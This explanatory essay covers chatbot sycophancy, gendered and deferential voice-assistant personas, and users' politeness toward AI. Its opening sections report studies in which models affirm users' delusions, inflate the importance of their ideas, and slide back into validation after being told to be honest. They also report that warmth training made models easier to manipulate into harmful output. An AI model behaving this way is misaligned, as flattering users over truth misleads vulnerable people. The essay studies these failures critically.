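Training examples could instead combine warmth with disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists, who have to contradict people without driving them away. Cheung and Yang (2026) apply a similar idea to safety in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They found that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output, a problem that Ibrahim's simpler refusal test did not reveal. They propose rewriting the user's messages in the training conversations to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. The training data would then contain many examples of friendly replies that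 don't go along with the user.

Preference training could reward warmth and accuracy together, for example by giving credit for warmth only when the answer is correct. That would stop a sympathetic wrong answer from scoring higher than a blunt correct one, though it would help much less with questions about quarrels, which have no reference answer to check against. When Shi and colleagues trained one small model with a reward centred on empathy, it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

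A model can also become too resistant to correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reason. If a user points out a real mistake, a model that has learned never to give way will keep its wrong answer. Tests should therefore include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

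Telling a model to be honest is the easiest remedy, but the effect may not last through a conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users describe delusional ideas to several recent models. When instructed at the fourth turn to be honest, the models explicitly disagreed, but they went back to affirming the ideas within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly outside the conversation, so the failure didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Luthra suspects that each validating reply made the next one more likely, but did not test this. The tests were small and informal, and mostly used one model.

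In newer models, friendliness and credulity can vary independently to some extent. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and measured how often certain behaviours appeared in the models' replies.

| Model | Affirms the user | Ascribes grand significance to the user's ideas | Dismisses contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
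| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 49.1% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.4 affirmed users about 30% less often than GPT-4o and inflated the importance of their ideas about 85% less often. Grok 4.20 was less affirming than GPT-4o but inflated the importance of users' ideas slightly more. The table shows that a model can be encouraging in most of its replies without telling people they have made a historic discovery. It can't show what caused GPT-5.4's improvement, because these models differ in far more than tone.

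Psychologists and psychiatrists in New York and London also found large differences between models. They wrote messages for a fictional user who gradually comes to believe the world is a computer simulation, and tested five models at different points in the conversation. They found GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to be high-risk. The lead author, Luke Nicholls, says in Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* that reinforcing delusions is a "preventable alignment failure" and not inherent in the technology.

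Most such tests send messages straight to the model through a programming interface. People normally use an app, which may add its own system prompt, memories of earlier chats and a personality setting. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two and notes that researchers almost never test the apps. Before releasing a friendly personality setting, a developer could ask the same factual questions under every setting, with and without a sad remark and a wrong guess from the user, and count the errors.

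## Voices, gender and deferential personas

Listeners usually hear the voice of a spoken warning or a voice assistant as male or female. The choice of voice doesn't change what the message says, so if it changes how people respond, the reason must be either that one voice is easier to hear over background noise or that listeners associate different things with men and women. Aircraft designers had to make this choice decades before phone makers did.

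### Betty in the cockpit

The American B-58 bomber carried taped voice warnings in the early 1960s. Time's *Science* column described how Gina Drazin, a secretary at the aircraft firm Northrop, recorded messages such as "Oxygen quantity low" in warm, well-modulated tones. In the 1970s, engineers developing the F-15 fighter found that pilots reacted too slowly to warning lights, so the engineers added a voice. The historian of technology Bell writes in *Bitching Betty Speaks* that a test pilot said everything had worked wonderfully "except for that Bitching Betty", and the nickname stuck.

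Bell writes that the engineers "purportedly" chose a female voice because it would stand out to male pilots. Bell is right to be cautious, because cockpit practice varied. Robert Arrabito, a Canadian defence scientist, reported in *The Relation of Vocal Emotions and Gender to Convey Urgency of Verbal Auditory Warnings* (2001) that most Canadian military aircraft used a male voice. The military standards he reviewed didn't specify the speaker's sex.

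Some pilots do support the explanation. In Speech Technology's *The Voice of the F-18 Is Female, Southern, and Not a Professional*, a navy commander recalls that the voice got pilots' attention because most of the radio traffic was male. In a British trial of a collision warning system, reported in 1996, the crew asked for a female voice after the first flight because they thought it would be clearer.

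If the female warning voice stands out because of contrast, its advantage should shrink as more women use the radio. An F-15 pilot describes something like this in Hush-Kit's *F-15 pilot shares the history of ‘Bitchin’ Betty’* (2018). Women were flying the tankers and transport aircraft around him, so a female voice was no longer a novelty. In dogfights he sometimes missed the warning and learned of it only from the cockpit video. But a pilot in a dogfight might miss any voice, so his account is weak evidence about the effect of the speaker's sex.

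### Speaker sex, noise and urgency

In Arrabito's 2001 experiment, 52 people did a visual tracking task while they listened through headphones for six warning words, such as "Climb" and "Gear", and pressed a button to identify each one. In the preliminary results, they responded 45 milliseconds sooner when a woman spoke, but the advantage did not last.

Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) summarises the finished work, which Arrabito published in 2009. When it was quiet, the speaker's sex made no difference. When the researchers played a babble of voices to imitate radio traffic, both male and female listeners identified more warnings correctly, and faster, if a man spoke them in a monotone or an urgent style.

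Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017), in *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, found the opposite. They asked 2,669 people from 95 countries to rate recordings in which a self-driving car tells its driver to take over. With loud driving noise, raters found the female voice easier to understand than the male one. But the female recording was about a third louder on average before the researchers added the noise (0.051 against 0.038 on their volume scale), which could explain the result.

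Both studies also compared one man's voice with one woman's, so any difference between them may have nothing to do with the speakers' sex. Arrabito himself called for tests with several speakers of each sex.

The type of noise also matters, because noise masks speech most where the two share frequencies. A voice that stands out against an engine may be hard to hear over other voices, and the best voice for a car may not suit a fighter jet. In *The use of male or female voices in warnings systems* (2003), Judy Edworthy and her colleagues at the University of Plymouth recommended taking this masking into account when choosing a speaker. They found only negligible differences between male and female speakers.

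Edworthy's group also studied how urgent a warning sounds. In Weedon, Hellier and colleagues' *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, people rated words spoken in urgent, non-urgent and monotone styles, and their ratings varied with the style. The researchers then used measurements of the recordings to build synthetic warnings. In a later experiment reported by Times Higher Education, both men and women rated words in a "female and fearful" tone as the most urgent.

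The 2003 work found that knowing a speaker's sex had no effect on judgements of urgency once the researchers accounted for acoustics, so the result above need not mean that people respond to a woman in distress. Women's voices can convey a wider range of urgency because they are generally higher and vary more in pitch. Designers can also change how urgent a message sounds without changing the speaker. In the driving study, speech sounded steadily more urgent as it got faster. The raters did not have to take over a car, so the study doesn't show how quickly they would have reacted.

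### The same words from male and female computers

In 1997, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green tested the effect of the social associations of male and female computer voices. Forty people listened to a computer tutor them on subjects including computers, love and relationships. A second computer then evaluated the tutor, mostly with praise. Each computer had either a male or a female voice, and its words were the same either way.

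The experiment tested three stereotypes. First, participants thought the tutor was more competent and friendlier when a male voice praised it than when a female voice gave the same praise. Second, they found the female evaluator less friendly than the male one. Nass and his colleagues regarded evaluating someone's work as a dominant act, which people tend to resent more in women. Third, participants rated the female tutor as a better teacher of love and relationships and the male tutor as a better teacher of computing. Afterwards they denied that the voice had influenced them.

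The experiment probably exaggerated the effects because only about 20 people heard each voice. All three results were ratings, so they don't show that anyone learned more from one voice or would have followed its advice.

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, retested the third stereotype with 85 students and modern synthetic voices. The voice's gender affected neither the students' ratings of the tutor nor their memory for the facts, on either topic. However, students rated tutors with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than tutors with an American accent, though they remembered the facts equally well.

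The new experiment can't show that gender stereotypes about machines have faded since 1997. Each student heard the female voice on one topic and the male voice on the other, so the test of the stereotype compared two groups of about 42 students. Groups of that size could easily miss an effect of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. The facts also appeared on the screen as text, which may have made the voice less important. The experiment did not test the findings on praise and dominance, because no computer evaluated another.

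Other results are mixed. Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg (2020) found that people rated a female-voiced assistant as more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. In a test of voices for automated phone lines, callers rated male voices as more usable but no more trustworthy. In a 2005 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, people discussed dating norms with a robot that had a male or a female voice and matching lip colour. Participants said more to the male robot overall, but men said more to the female one.

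Perugia and Lisy (2023) reviewed 35 papers on humanoid robots and found that a robot's apparent gender had little effect on whether people liked or accepted it. Its strongest effect was on stereotyping. People may therefore expect different skills from a machine that seems female without being any less willing to use it. The review wasn't a meta-analysis, so it gives no average size for these effects.

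### The UNESCO report

Apple's Siri, released in 2011, had a female voice by default in the United States. When a user called it a bitch, it replied, "I'd blush if I could." West, Kraut and Ei Chew's *I'd blush if I could*, a 2019 UNESCO report on women and digital skills, took its title from that reply. The report argued that female default voices, combined with meek or flirtatious answers to abuse, reinforce the idea that women should be obliging.

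The report's observations about the products are well supported. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Siri's reply was also documented. Apple had changed it to "I don't know how to respond to that" by April 2019, according to *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a summary by EQUALS, the digital equality partnership that worked on the report.

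The report's explanation for this is less certain. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* summarises it as a shortage of women in the teams that build such products. Bell's history partly supports this. In 1983 the sociologist Steven Leveen asked why so many talking machines had female voices, and the mostly male executives he spoke to offered little more than assumptions. One said that a male voice in a supermarket scanner sounded "just a little bit strange". Firms paid extra for female voices, which needed more data on the chip.

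But women also worked to create female synthetic voices. Ann Syrdal's team at Bell Labs built what some specialists consider the first high-quality one, and Caroline Henton, who later worked on Siri, argued for better ones. They regarded the lack of good female voices as a form of sexism, since engineers had long used men's speech as the standard. More women on a team might therefore have changed Siri's answer to the insult without changing its voice.

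The main causal claim is that the assistants' voices affect users. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists concerns that they spread gender bias and model acceptance of harassment. The proposed mechanism is repetition. A child who hears a female voice take orders all day may come to expect the same of women. In 1983, Leveen similarly worried that talking machines would influence children's ideas about which careers were open to them.

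The UNESCO claim needs evidence that using a machine changes how people think about or treat women. The experiments by Nass and his successors can't confirm it, because they measured the opposite process, in which stereotypes about people affect judgements of machines. In one relevant study (Schumacher, 2022), computer science students listened to gendered and genderless AI voices in a trial workshop and discussed their own prejudices. They became more aware of their biases, but the discussion may have mattered more than the voices.

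A direct test would randomly give households a male-voiced or female-voiced assistant for several months, then measure how people in those households judged and treated women who gave instructions or refused requests. Comparing countries would be cheaper but much less convincing. Siri launched with a male voice in Britain and a female voice in the United States, for example, but the two countries differ in too many other ways. The effect of one device may be small compared with that of family, school and television, so a study would need many households to detect it. Without such evidence, the claim is plausible but unproven.

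If a product responds to insults by flirting, the firm that makes it has a reason to change that response, whatever its long-term effect. The response treats abuse as a joke, and many people would object to a firm choosing it.

### Whether users prefer female voices

Firms can reply that they give customers the voices they want. Some research supports this. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite studies in which people found female voices more pleasant, and in their own results the American female voice was the most pleasant at slow speeds. But as with intelligibility, a preference for one woman's voice over one man's doesn't establish a preference for women's voices in general.

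Preference also depends on the task. Chrysler gave its 1983 cars a male voice because testers disliked a woman telling them their oil pressure was low. The British supermarket chain Tesco switched its self-checkouts from a female to a male voice in 2015. Bell notes that Homer Simpson's was the most downloaded satnav voice before Google Maps became common, which suggests many drivers cared more about amusement than authority.

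Sales and usage figures can't show whether people prefer a female voice either. If few people change a default, most owners of an assistant with a default female voice will keep it whether they prefer it or merely tolerate it. A firm could learn more by assigning voices at random and counting how many people switch away from each.

Even a real preference wouldn't justify giving everyone the same voice. If 60% of users prefer a female voice and 40% a male one, a female default suits only the 60%, while a short menu at setup could suit everyone. Some users may also prefer a female assistant because they expect women to serve them. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Seeking a choice of voices in conversational computing* presents this as a dilemma for designers, who can profit from following a stereotype. Nass called such stereotypes regrettable and even pernicious but, according to Bell, justified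 using them in voice interfaces.

### From defaults to menus

Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* says that Apple revised Siri's answer to insults after the news site Quartz investigated in 2017 how assistants responded to abuse. The UNESCO report appeared two years later, so it can't have caused that change. EQUALS considered the new answer flatter but still submissive.

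Companies were slower to change the default voices. In 2019 Google began randomly assigning a male- or female-sounding voice to new users of its assistant in several languages, and labelled the voices by colour. In spring 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri by default and asked them to choose a voice during setup. Amazon added a masculine voice for Alexa that year but kept the original as the default.

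Another approach was to create a voice that people would hear as neither male nor female. A group that included Copenhagen Pride released one called Q in 2019. Its makers adjusted the pitch to between 145 and 175 hertz, where men's and women's voices overlap, and tested versions on about 4,600 people. Q was only a demonstration, but in 2022 Apple added a Siri voice that many listeners find hard to classify as male or female.

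Gender-ambiguous voices may not remove gender from the interaction. *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a paper on how people personify assistants, cites research in which listeners still assigned a male or female gender to such voices. However, Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite findings that people don't always think of a female-voiced assistant as female, and sometimes regard it as neutral or as something else.

Ambiguity can also arise by accident. Bazilinskyy and de Winter used a synthetic voice, Deepa, that was meant to sound female and had an Indian accent. About 10% of answers misidentified its gender, compared with 4% for the other voices, and the researchers also had trouble telling its gender.

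OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT voice called Sky in September 2023. After the company demonstrated a more expressive voice mode in May 2024, many listeners compared Sky to Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice the system and she had declined. Altman had posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said it had cast another actress for the voice before approaching Johansson and had not meant to imitate her.

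At the request of the American broadcaster NPR, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. They found Johansson's voice more similar to Sky than 98% of the others, though their software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even closer. Such a comparison cannot show whether the resemblance was intentional. Critics also objected to the flirtatious manner of the demonstration, and replacing the actress would have resolved only Johansson's complaint.

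By 2025, most of the newer conversational assistants let users choose from several voices. ChatGPT had nine, with names such as Cove and Juniper, and Anthropic launched a voice mode for its Claude chatbot with five. Alexa still had a female-sounding default. These settings vary by language and country and can change with any update, so the 2019 count and the 2025 options may not match what a new user hears in 2026.

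### Deference without gender

The debate over Siri combined two design choices, its voice and how deferential its words were. A deferential persona places the machine below the user, for example by asking permission, apologising readily or accepting insults, and it can be used with a male or female voice.

| Voice | Commanding | Deferential |
|---|---|---|
| Female | An F-15 warning: "Pull up" | Siri's early reply: "I'd blush if I could" |
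| Male | A Boeing airliner's terrain warning | Jarvis, the butler-like computer in *Iron Man* |

Siri's reply to insults was servile because of its wording, so a male voice would have been neither necessary nor sufficient to fix it. A better model is the direct, formal refusal that people found most appropriate in Mott's robot experiment.

Deferential wording can make a message seem less urgent. In the driving study, people rated "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" as the most urgent phrases and "Could you please take over?" as the least. Phrases that sounded more urgent also sounded more commanding and usually less pleasant. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which drivers reacted 1.3 seconds faster to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones. But the urgent request warned of a collision and the other of a weak GPS signal, so the drivers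 had good reason to react faster whatever the wording.

Deferential speech can make human speakers less credible. In 1978, Bonnie Erickson and colleagues presented the same courtroom testimony in two styles. People found the witness, whether a man or a woman, less credible when the testimony contained many hedges, polite forms and questioning intonations.

A speaker can seem less credible without being less influential. Linda Carli (1990) had students listen to a man or a woman make the same argument in assertive or tentative language. Listeners of both sexes thought the tentative woman less competent than the assertive one, yet she persuaded men more than the assertive woman did, and women less. The man was equally persuasive in either style.

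Carli's result is about people and is more than 30 years old, so it may not hold for a synthetic voice. If it does, a firm that tests a deferential female assistant mainly on men could find that it persuades them and miss that women take it less seriously. A test that averaged men's and women's responses might find no effect of deference.

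## How people speak to machines

Under politeness theory, people have little reason to soften a request to a chatbot, because it has no obvious feelings to hurt and cannot punish rudeness. Many people say they soften their requests anyway, but records of what they type suggest they do so less than they claim.

### Polls and conversation logs

In June 2019, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans with a smart speaker said "please" to it at least occasionally (62% of women and 45% of men), while 19% did so frequently. YouGov asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries a similar question in June and July 2025. According to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, 43% said they regularly used "please" or "thank you", 18% always did, and 17% never did. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates highest, at 55.5%. In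 the United States, Denmark and Sweden, more than 40% of users rarely or never used such words.

Surveys find higher rates of politeness to AI when their questions are looser. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey in which 67% of American AI users said they were polite to it. Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI* describes a poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, in which 86% said they used "please" and "thank you" with it, but only 27% did so every time.

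Logs of real conversations give much lower figures. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over two weeks in April and May 2026, using a language model to sort them by the user's tone.

| User's tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt (bare requests, no softening, no acknowledgement of the replies) | 81.5% |
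| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite ("please", thanks, hedges, appreciation) | 5.6% |
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential (excessive apology or hedging) | 0.4% |

The researchers checked each of their classifications by hand on only ten conversations, so the line between blunt and neutral is uncertain. But neither category contains much courtesy, and together they make up 93% of the total.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, each a single message from a ChatGPT conversation that the user had chosen to share publicly. The share of requests with a politeness marker fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. The drop is unlikely to be sampling error, but ChatGPT gained many users in those two years, and the newcomers may simply have been blunter than the early users.

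Requests also became more fragmentary. Someone who might once have typed "translate this to English" could now type "to English" and rely on the chatbot to work out the rest. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. This may explain some of the decline in courtesy, since people who leave out the verb are likely to leave out "please" as well.

Politeness also varies within a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that "please" became more common after the first message and that thanks usually came in the last one. The paper suggests that people start out as if they were using a search engine, then begin to write as they would to a person. People who send a second message may also have been politer from the start than those who leave after one.

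### Why the polls and the logs differ

The polls count people, while the logs count conversations or messages, so heavy users make up a larger share of the logs. The results can therefore differ even if nobody exaggerates their politeness in a poll. Suppose that 43 of 100 users have five conversations a week and are polite in half of them, while the other 57 have 20 a week and are never polite. A poll would find that 43% are regularly polite, but a log would show courtesy in only about 8% of conversations.

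Some people probably exaggerate how polite they are because they want to give a flattering answer. They may also remember the warm "thank you" at the end of a long session better than the 20 curt messages before it. The populations differ too. YouGov's question covered voice assistants as well as chatbots, the Claude logs come from one company's users, and people who share a conversation publicly may pick one that makes them look good.

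Comparing people's answers with their own logs would show how much each of these matters. The bias in people's answers may not always be in the same direction. Participants in Nass, Moon and Carney's experiment denied that they would be polite to a computer, but their ratings suggested they had been.

### Orders to a robot arm

Polls and logs don't show how similar people speak to a human in the same situation. For *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) recorded 13 German speakers assembling an IKEA shelf. Seven worked with a robot arm that seemed to talk, but hidden researchers steered it and managed its speech. The other six worked in pairs. The researchers classified every utterance in which a speaker tried to get their partner to do or say something.

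| | To the robot | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| All such utterances | 327 | 72 |
| Direct orders ("Let go") | 205 (63%) | 15 (21%) |
| Questions needing a spoken answer ("Like this?") | 67 (20%) | 40 (56%) |
| Softening words and forms | 24 (7 per 100) | 14 (19 per 100) |
| "Bitte" ("please") | 7 | 0 |

Coelho and colleagues note that people used slightly more softeners in total with the robot than with each other, and said "bitte" ("please") only to the robot. But people made more than four times as many requests of the robot, so they used fewer softeners per request. The absence of "bitte" between people is weak evidence of a difference. If people said it to each other as often as they did to the robot, about once in 47 utterances, a set of 72 utterances would contain none about a fifth of the time.

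The difference in direct orders is large, and the researchers attribute it to people treating the robot as a subordinate. The task may explain part of it. People have to say "stop" and "one moment" far more often to a robot arm that can't detect what they intend than to a person, and politeness theory allows such messages to be blunt. One group also had only seven people and the other only three pairs, so one talkative participant could shift the percentages considerably.

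### The reasons people give

The most common reason for being polite to machines is ordinary decency or habit. In the TechRadar survey, 82% of the polite Americans said it was simply nice to say "please" and "thank you". A user quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* said "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". Others want to protect their own character. One office worker told the pollsters, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot". Several others in that poll believed courtesy gets better answers.

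The remaining 18% of TechRadar's polite Americans, or about 12% of all the American AI users in the survey, said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. The two reasons add up to exactly 100%, so people probably had to choose between them, and some may have picked the uprising as a joke. A milder version of the idea was more common in Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, where 39% of 2,000 people thought that past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow.

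In a TechRadar poll, two-fifths of the Americans who weren't polite to machines said they saw no point in politeness, and the rest said they wanted to keep their requests short.

### Whether commands carry over to people

Parents have worried since the first smart speakers that children who can order Alexa about will start to order people about. Many people also hope that being polite to machines will encourage politeness to people. In Scholastic's *Should we be polite to Alexa?*, the etiquette writer Thomas Farley argues that people who say "please" to a speaker are more likely to remember to say it to a person. Both claims assume that habits of speech transfer from machines to people.

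In 2021, Alexis Hiniker and her colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether children carry speech habits from machines to people. The study involved 22 children aged 5 to 10. An animated character on a screen sometimes spoke very slowly, and the children learned to speed it up by saying "bungo", a word the researchers had chosen. When a parent later began to speak slowly, most of the children tried "bungo" on the parent, but few tried it on a researcher they had just met.

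Children can carry a phrase from a machine to a person, but they also consider who the person is. In a single-visit experiment with an invented word, many children seemed to treat the word as a private joke with their parents. The experiment doesn't show that months of giving orders to a smart speaker would make a child curt at school, where teachers and other children would object.

The little evidence available on adults suggests that how they treat machines doesn't affect how they treat people. Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed 274 young adults at an American university and found no link between how politely they treated digital assistants and how they treated people. A survey like this can't establish cause, and its results are poor evidence about children who grow up with smart speakers, because the respondents learned their manners before they owned one.

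Companies responded to parents' worries with features that reward courtesy. In 2018 Amazon gave its children's speaker a setting that thanked a child for saying "please", and Google added a similar one called Pretty Please. Top Ten Reviews' *54% of Americans say "please" to their smart speaker* speculates that such efforts to teach children manners may help explain Pew's figures, but Pew didn't ask parents about those efforts.

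Machines can change how people speak to them. In a 2018 experiment by Bonfert and colleagues, a fictional voice assistant refused impolite requests from adults. The adults began to say "please" significantly more often, but many complained afterwards that a machine had no right to demand it. A gentler approach is to build courtesy into the phrase that wakes the device. Coelho and colleagues describe a study by Williams and colleagues (2020) in which 30 students dealt with a robot in a mock restaurant. Saying "Excuse me, Pepper" instead of "Hey, Pepper" seemed to encourage more indirect requests, which are usually politer.

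None of this shows that children who say "please" to a smart speaker say it more often to people. A child may learn that the word works on one device and not use it elsewhere. To find out, researchers could turn the reward on in a randomly chosen half of a group of households. Some months later, observers who don't know which households had the reward could count how often the children say "please" to other people.

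### Abuse, and the replies that reduce it

TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most users surveyed by Tidio, which sells customer service chatbots, had sworn at a chatbot at least once, often in a conversation where they were also polite. Such outbursts are rare as a share of all use. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of the Claude conversations. Even if every rude conversation was among these, fewer than 2% of the users who ran into trouble became rude. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic had already removed up to 5% of conversations for breaking its rules.

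Voice assistants and social chatbots seem to attract more abuse, much of it sexual. Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, then at Heriot-Watt University, entered a chatbot in an Amazon competition and estimated that about 4% of its conversations contained sexual harassment. In 2018 they sent abusive messages to a range of systems. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Some chatbots trained on human conversation gave replies that could be read as flirting, and others insulted the user back.

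The following year, Cercas Curry and Rieser asked a large group of online raters which replies to abuse were most appropriate. Polite refusal did well with everyone. Ratings of other replies, such as jokes, varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. This fits the experiment in which people preferred a robot's formal refusal, and is a strong argument against servile replies like Siri's. But the raters were onlookers, and a reply they approve of may not stop the person who sent the insult.

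Chin and colleagues (2020) studied how people feel when they abuse voice assistants. They had 98 participants insult, threaten or swear at three assistants, which avoided the subject, responded with empathy or retaliated. Participants felt more guilt and less anger after the empathetic replies. Guilt might make someone stop, though these participants were abusive only because the experiment required it.

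Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) at Stanford tested whether different replies stopped real users from being offensive to a chatbot. The chatbot talked to members of the public through Amazon's speakers and gave one of several replies when someone was offensive. After a standard evasive reply, 92% of offenders offended again. The best combination of replies cut that to 43%. Empathetic replies worked better than evasion or counter-attack. Steering the user to a new topic also helped, as did using their name if they had given it.

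A change of subject may work simply because it gives a bored user something else to say. That would still be useful to a developer, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from a more interesting conversation and not from remorse. People testing a speaker's limits may also respond differently from people who are angry with it.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a way to end a conversation. The company described this as a last resort for extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive messages, after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed. It told the models not to end a conversation when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. A user whose conversation ends can start another immediately or edit an earlier message.

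Anthropic's main stated reason for the feature was the possible welfare of the model. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and was looking for ways to reduce the harm, in case it does, that would impose little burden. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. A model trained on human writing could produce such language without feeling anything, so the case for the feature depends on it imposing little burden.

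The feature is untested as a way to improve users' behaviour. Giving users a new topic was one of the things that helped in the Stanford experiment, but ending a conversation doesn't do this, and a persistent user can start another in a few seconds.

### Whether polite prompts get better answers

Early research gave some support to the office workers who hope that courtesy improves the answers. Yin and colleagues (2024) tested models in English, Chinese and Japanese with prompts at several levels of politeness. They concluded that rude prompts often led to worse answers, but that extreme politeness didn't reliably help.

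*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) gives some of the English scores. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B, scored lowest with the rudest of eight prompts, which included "Answer this question you scumbag!" With the other seven, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed between 57% and 60%, and Llama2-70B's between 49% and 55%. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest. Its best and worst scores, 79.1% and 73.9%, came from two neighbouring levels in the middle of the politeness scale. If tone had driven the results, neighbouring levels should have scored alike, so other details of the wording probably mattered more.

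Dobariya and Kumar reported that rudeness helped GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. They gave it 50 questions with five kinds of opening, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

| Tone | Correct answers out of 50 (average of ten runs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 40.4 | 80.8% |
| Polite | 40.7 | 81.4% |
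| Neutral | 41.1 | 82.2% |
| Rude | 41.4 | 82.8% |
| Very rude | 42.4 | 84.8% |

The steady rise amounts to a gap of two questions out of 50 between top and bottom. If two questions changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, that would be no more surprising than two coin tosses landing the same way. Dobariya and Kumar found the difference highly statistically significant because they compared ten runs of the same questions. Their test shows that GPT-4o answered these 50 questions a little differently under each wording, but it provides almost no evidence about other questions. Every prompt, including the rudest, also contained the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question", so the experiment never tested rudeness on its own.

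Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, repeated the test with 1,446 questions on six subjects and three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout). They compared one very polite opening, one very rude one and no opening. The rude opening did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved it, better in five and the same in four. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The largest gap was 3.2 percentage points, for Llama on philosophy.

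Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects mostly fade when results are combined across subjects. Of the 12 combined comparisons with the rude opening, three showed significant differences, and rudeness did worse in all three, by at most 1.9 points. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini also did about 2 points worse with the very polite opening than with none. Insulting a chatbot therefore seems slightly more likely to hurt than to help, and effusive courtesy has no clear advantage over a plain question. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be even less sensitive to tone. Early results with o3, a stronger model, led Dobariya and Kumar to suspect that more advanced models can disregard it.

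Tone may matter more for longer answers, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. *No Universal Courtesy* scored the responses in 22,500 prompt-response pairs, across three languages, on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, though not for every language or model. Some of that gain could come from models matching the user's tone, since a civil reply would score better on toxicity without containing better information.

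### What "please" costs

In April 2025, Sam Altman replied to someone who wondered how much money OpenAI had lost in electricity costs from people saying "please" and "thank you". He put it at "tens of millions of dollars well spent". Altman gave no calculation or time period for the figure, but Šekrst and Karlić quote a version that presents it as an annual cost.

A rough estimate suggests that the electricity costs much less. Adding "please" to a request hardly changes the computing involved, but a separate "thank you" uses more electricity because the model has to write a reply. Altman said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, and OpenAI said that summer that users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. In Šekrst and Karlić's sample from 2025, 1.6% of prompts were purely social, such as greetings and thanks. If that share held for all users, these messages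 would use about 5 gigawatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $500,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

At the same price, courtesies sent as separate messages would use $10 million of electricity a year only if they made up nearly a third of all messages. The estimate leaves out the cost of the chips, and people may thank ChatGPT more often in private than in the conversations they share, but it would have to be about twenty times too low to match the bottom of Altman's range. A user who sends ten separate thank-yous a day uses about 12 cents of electricity a year on them.
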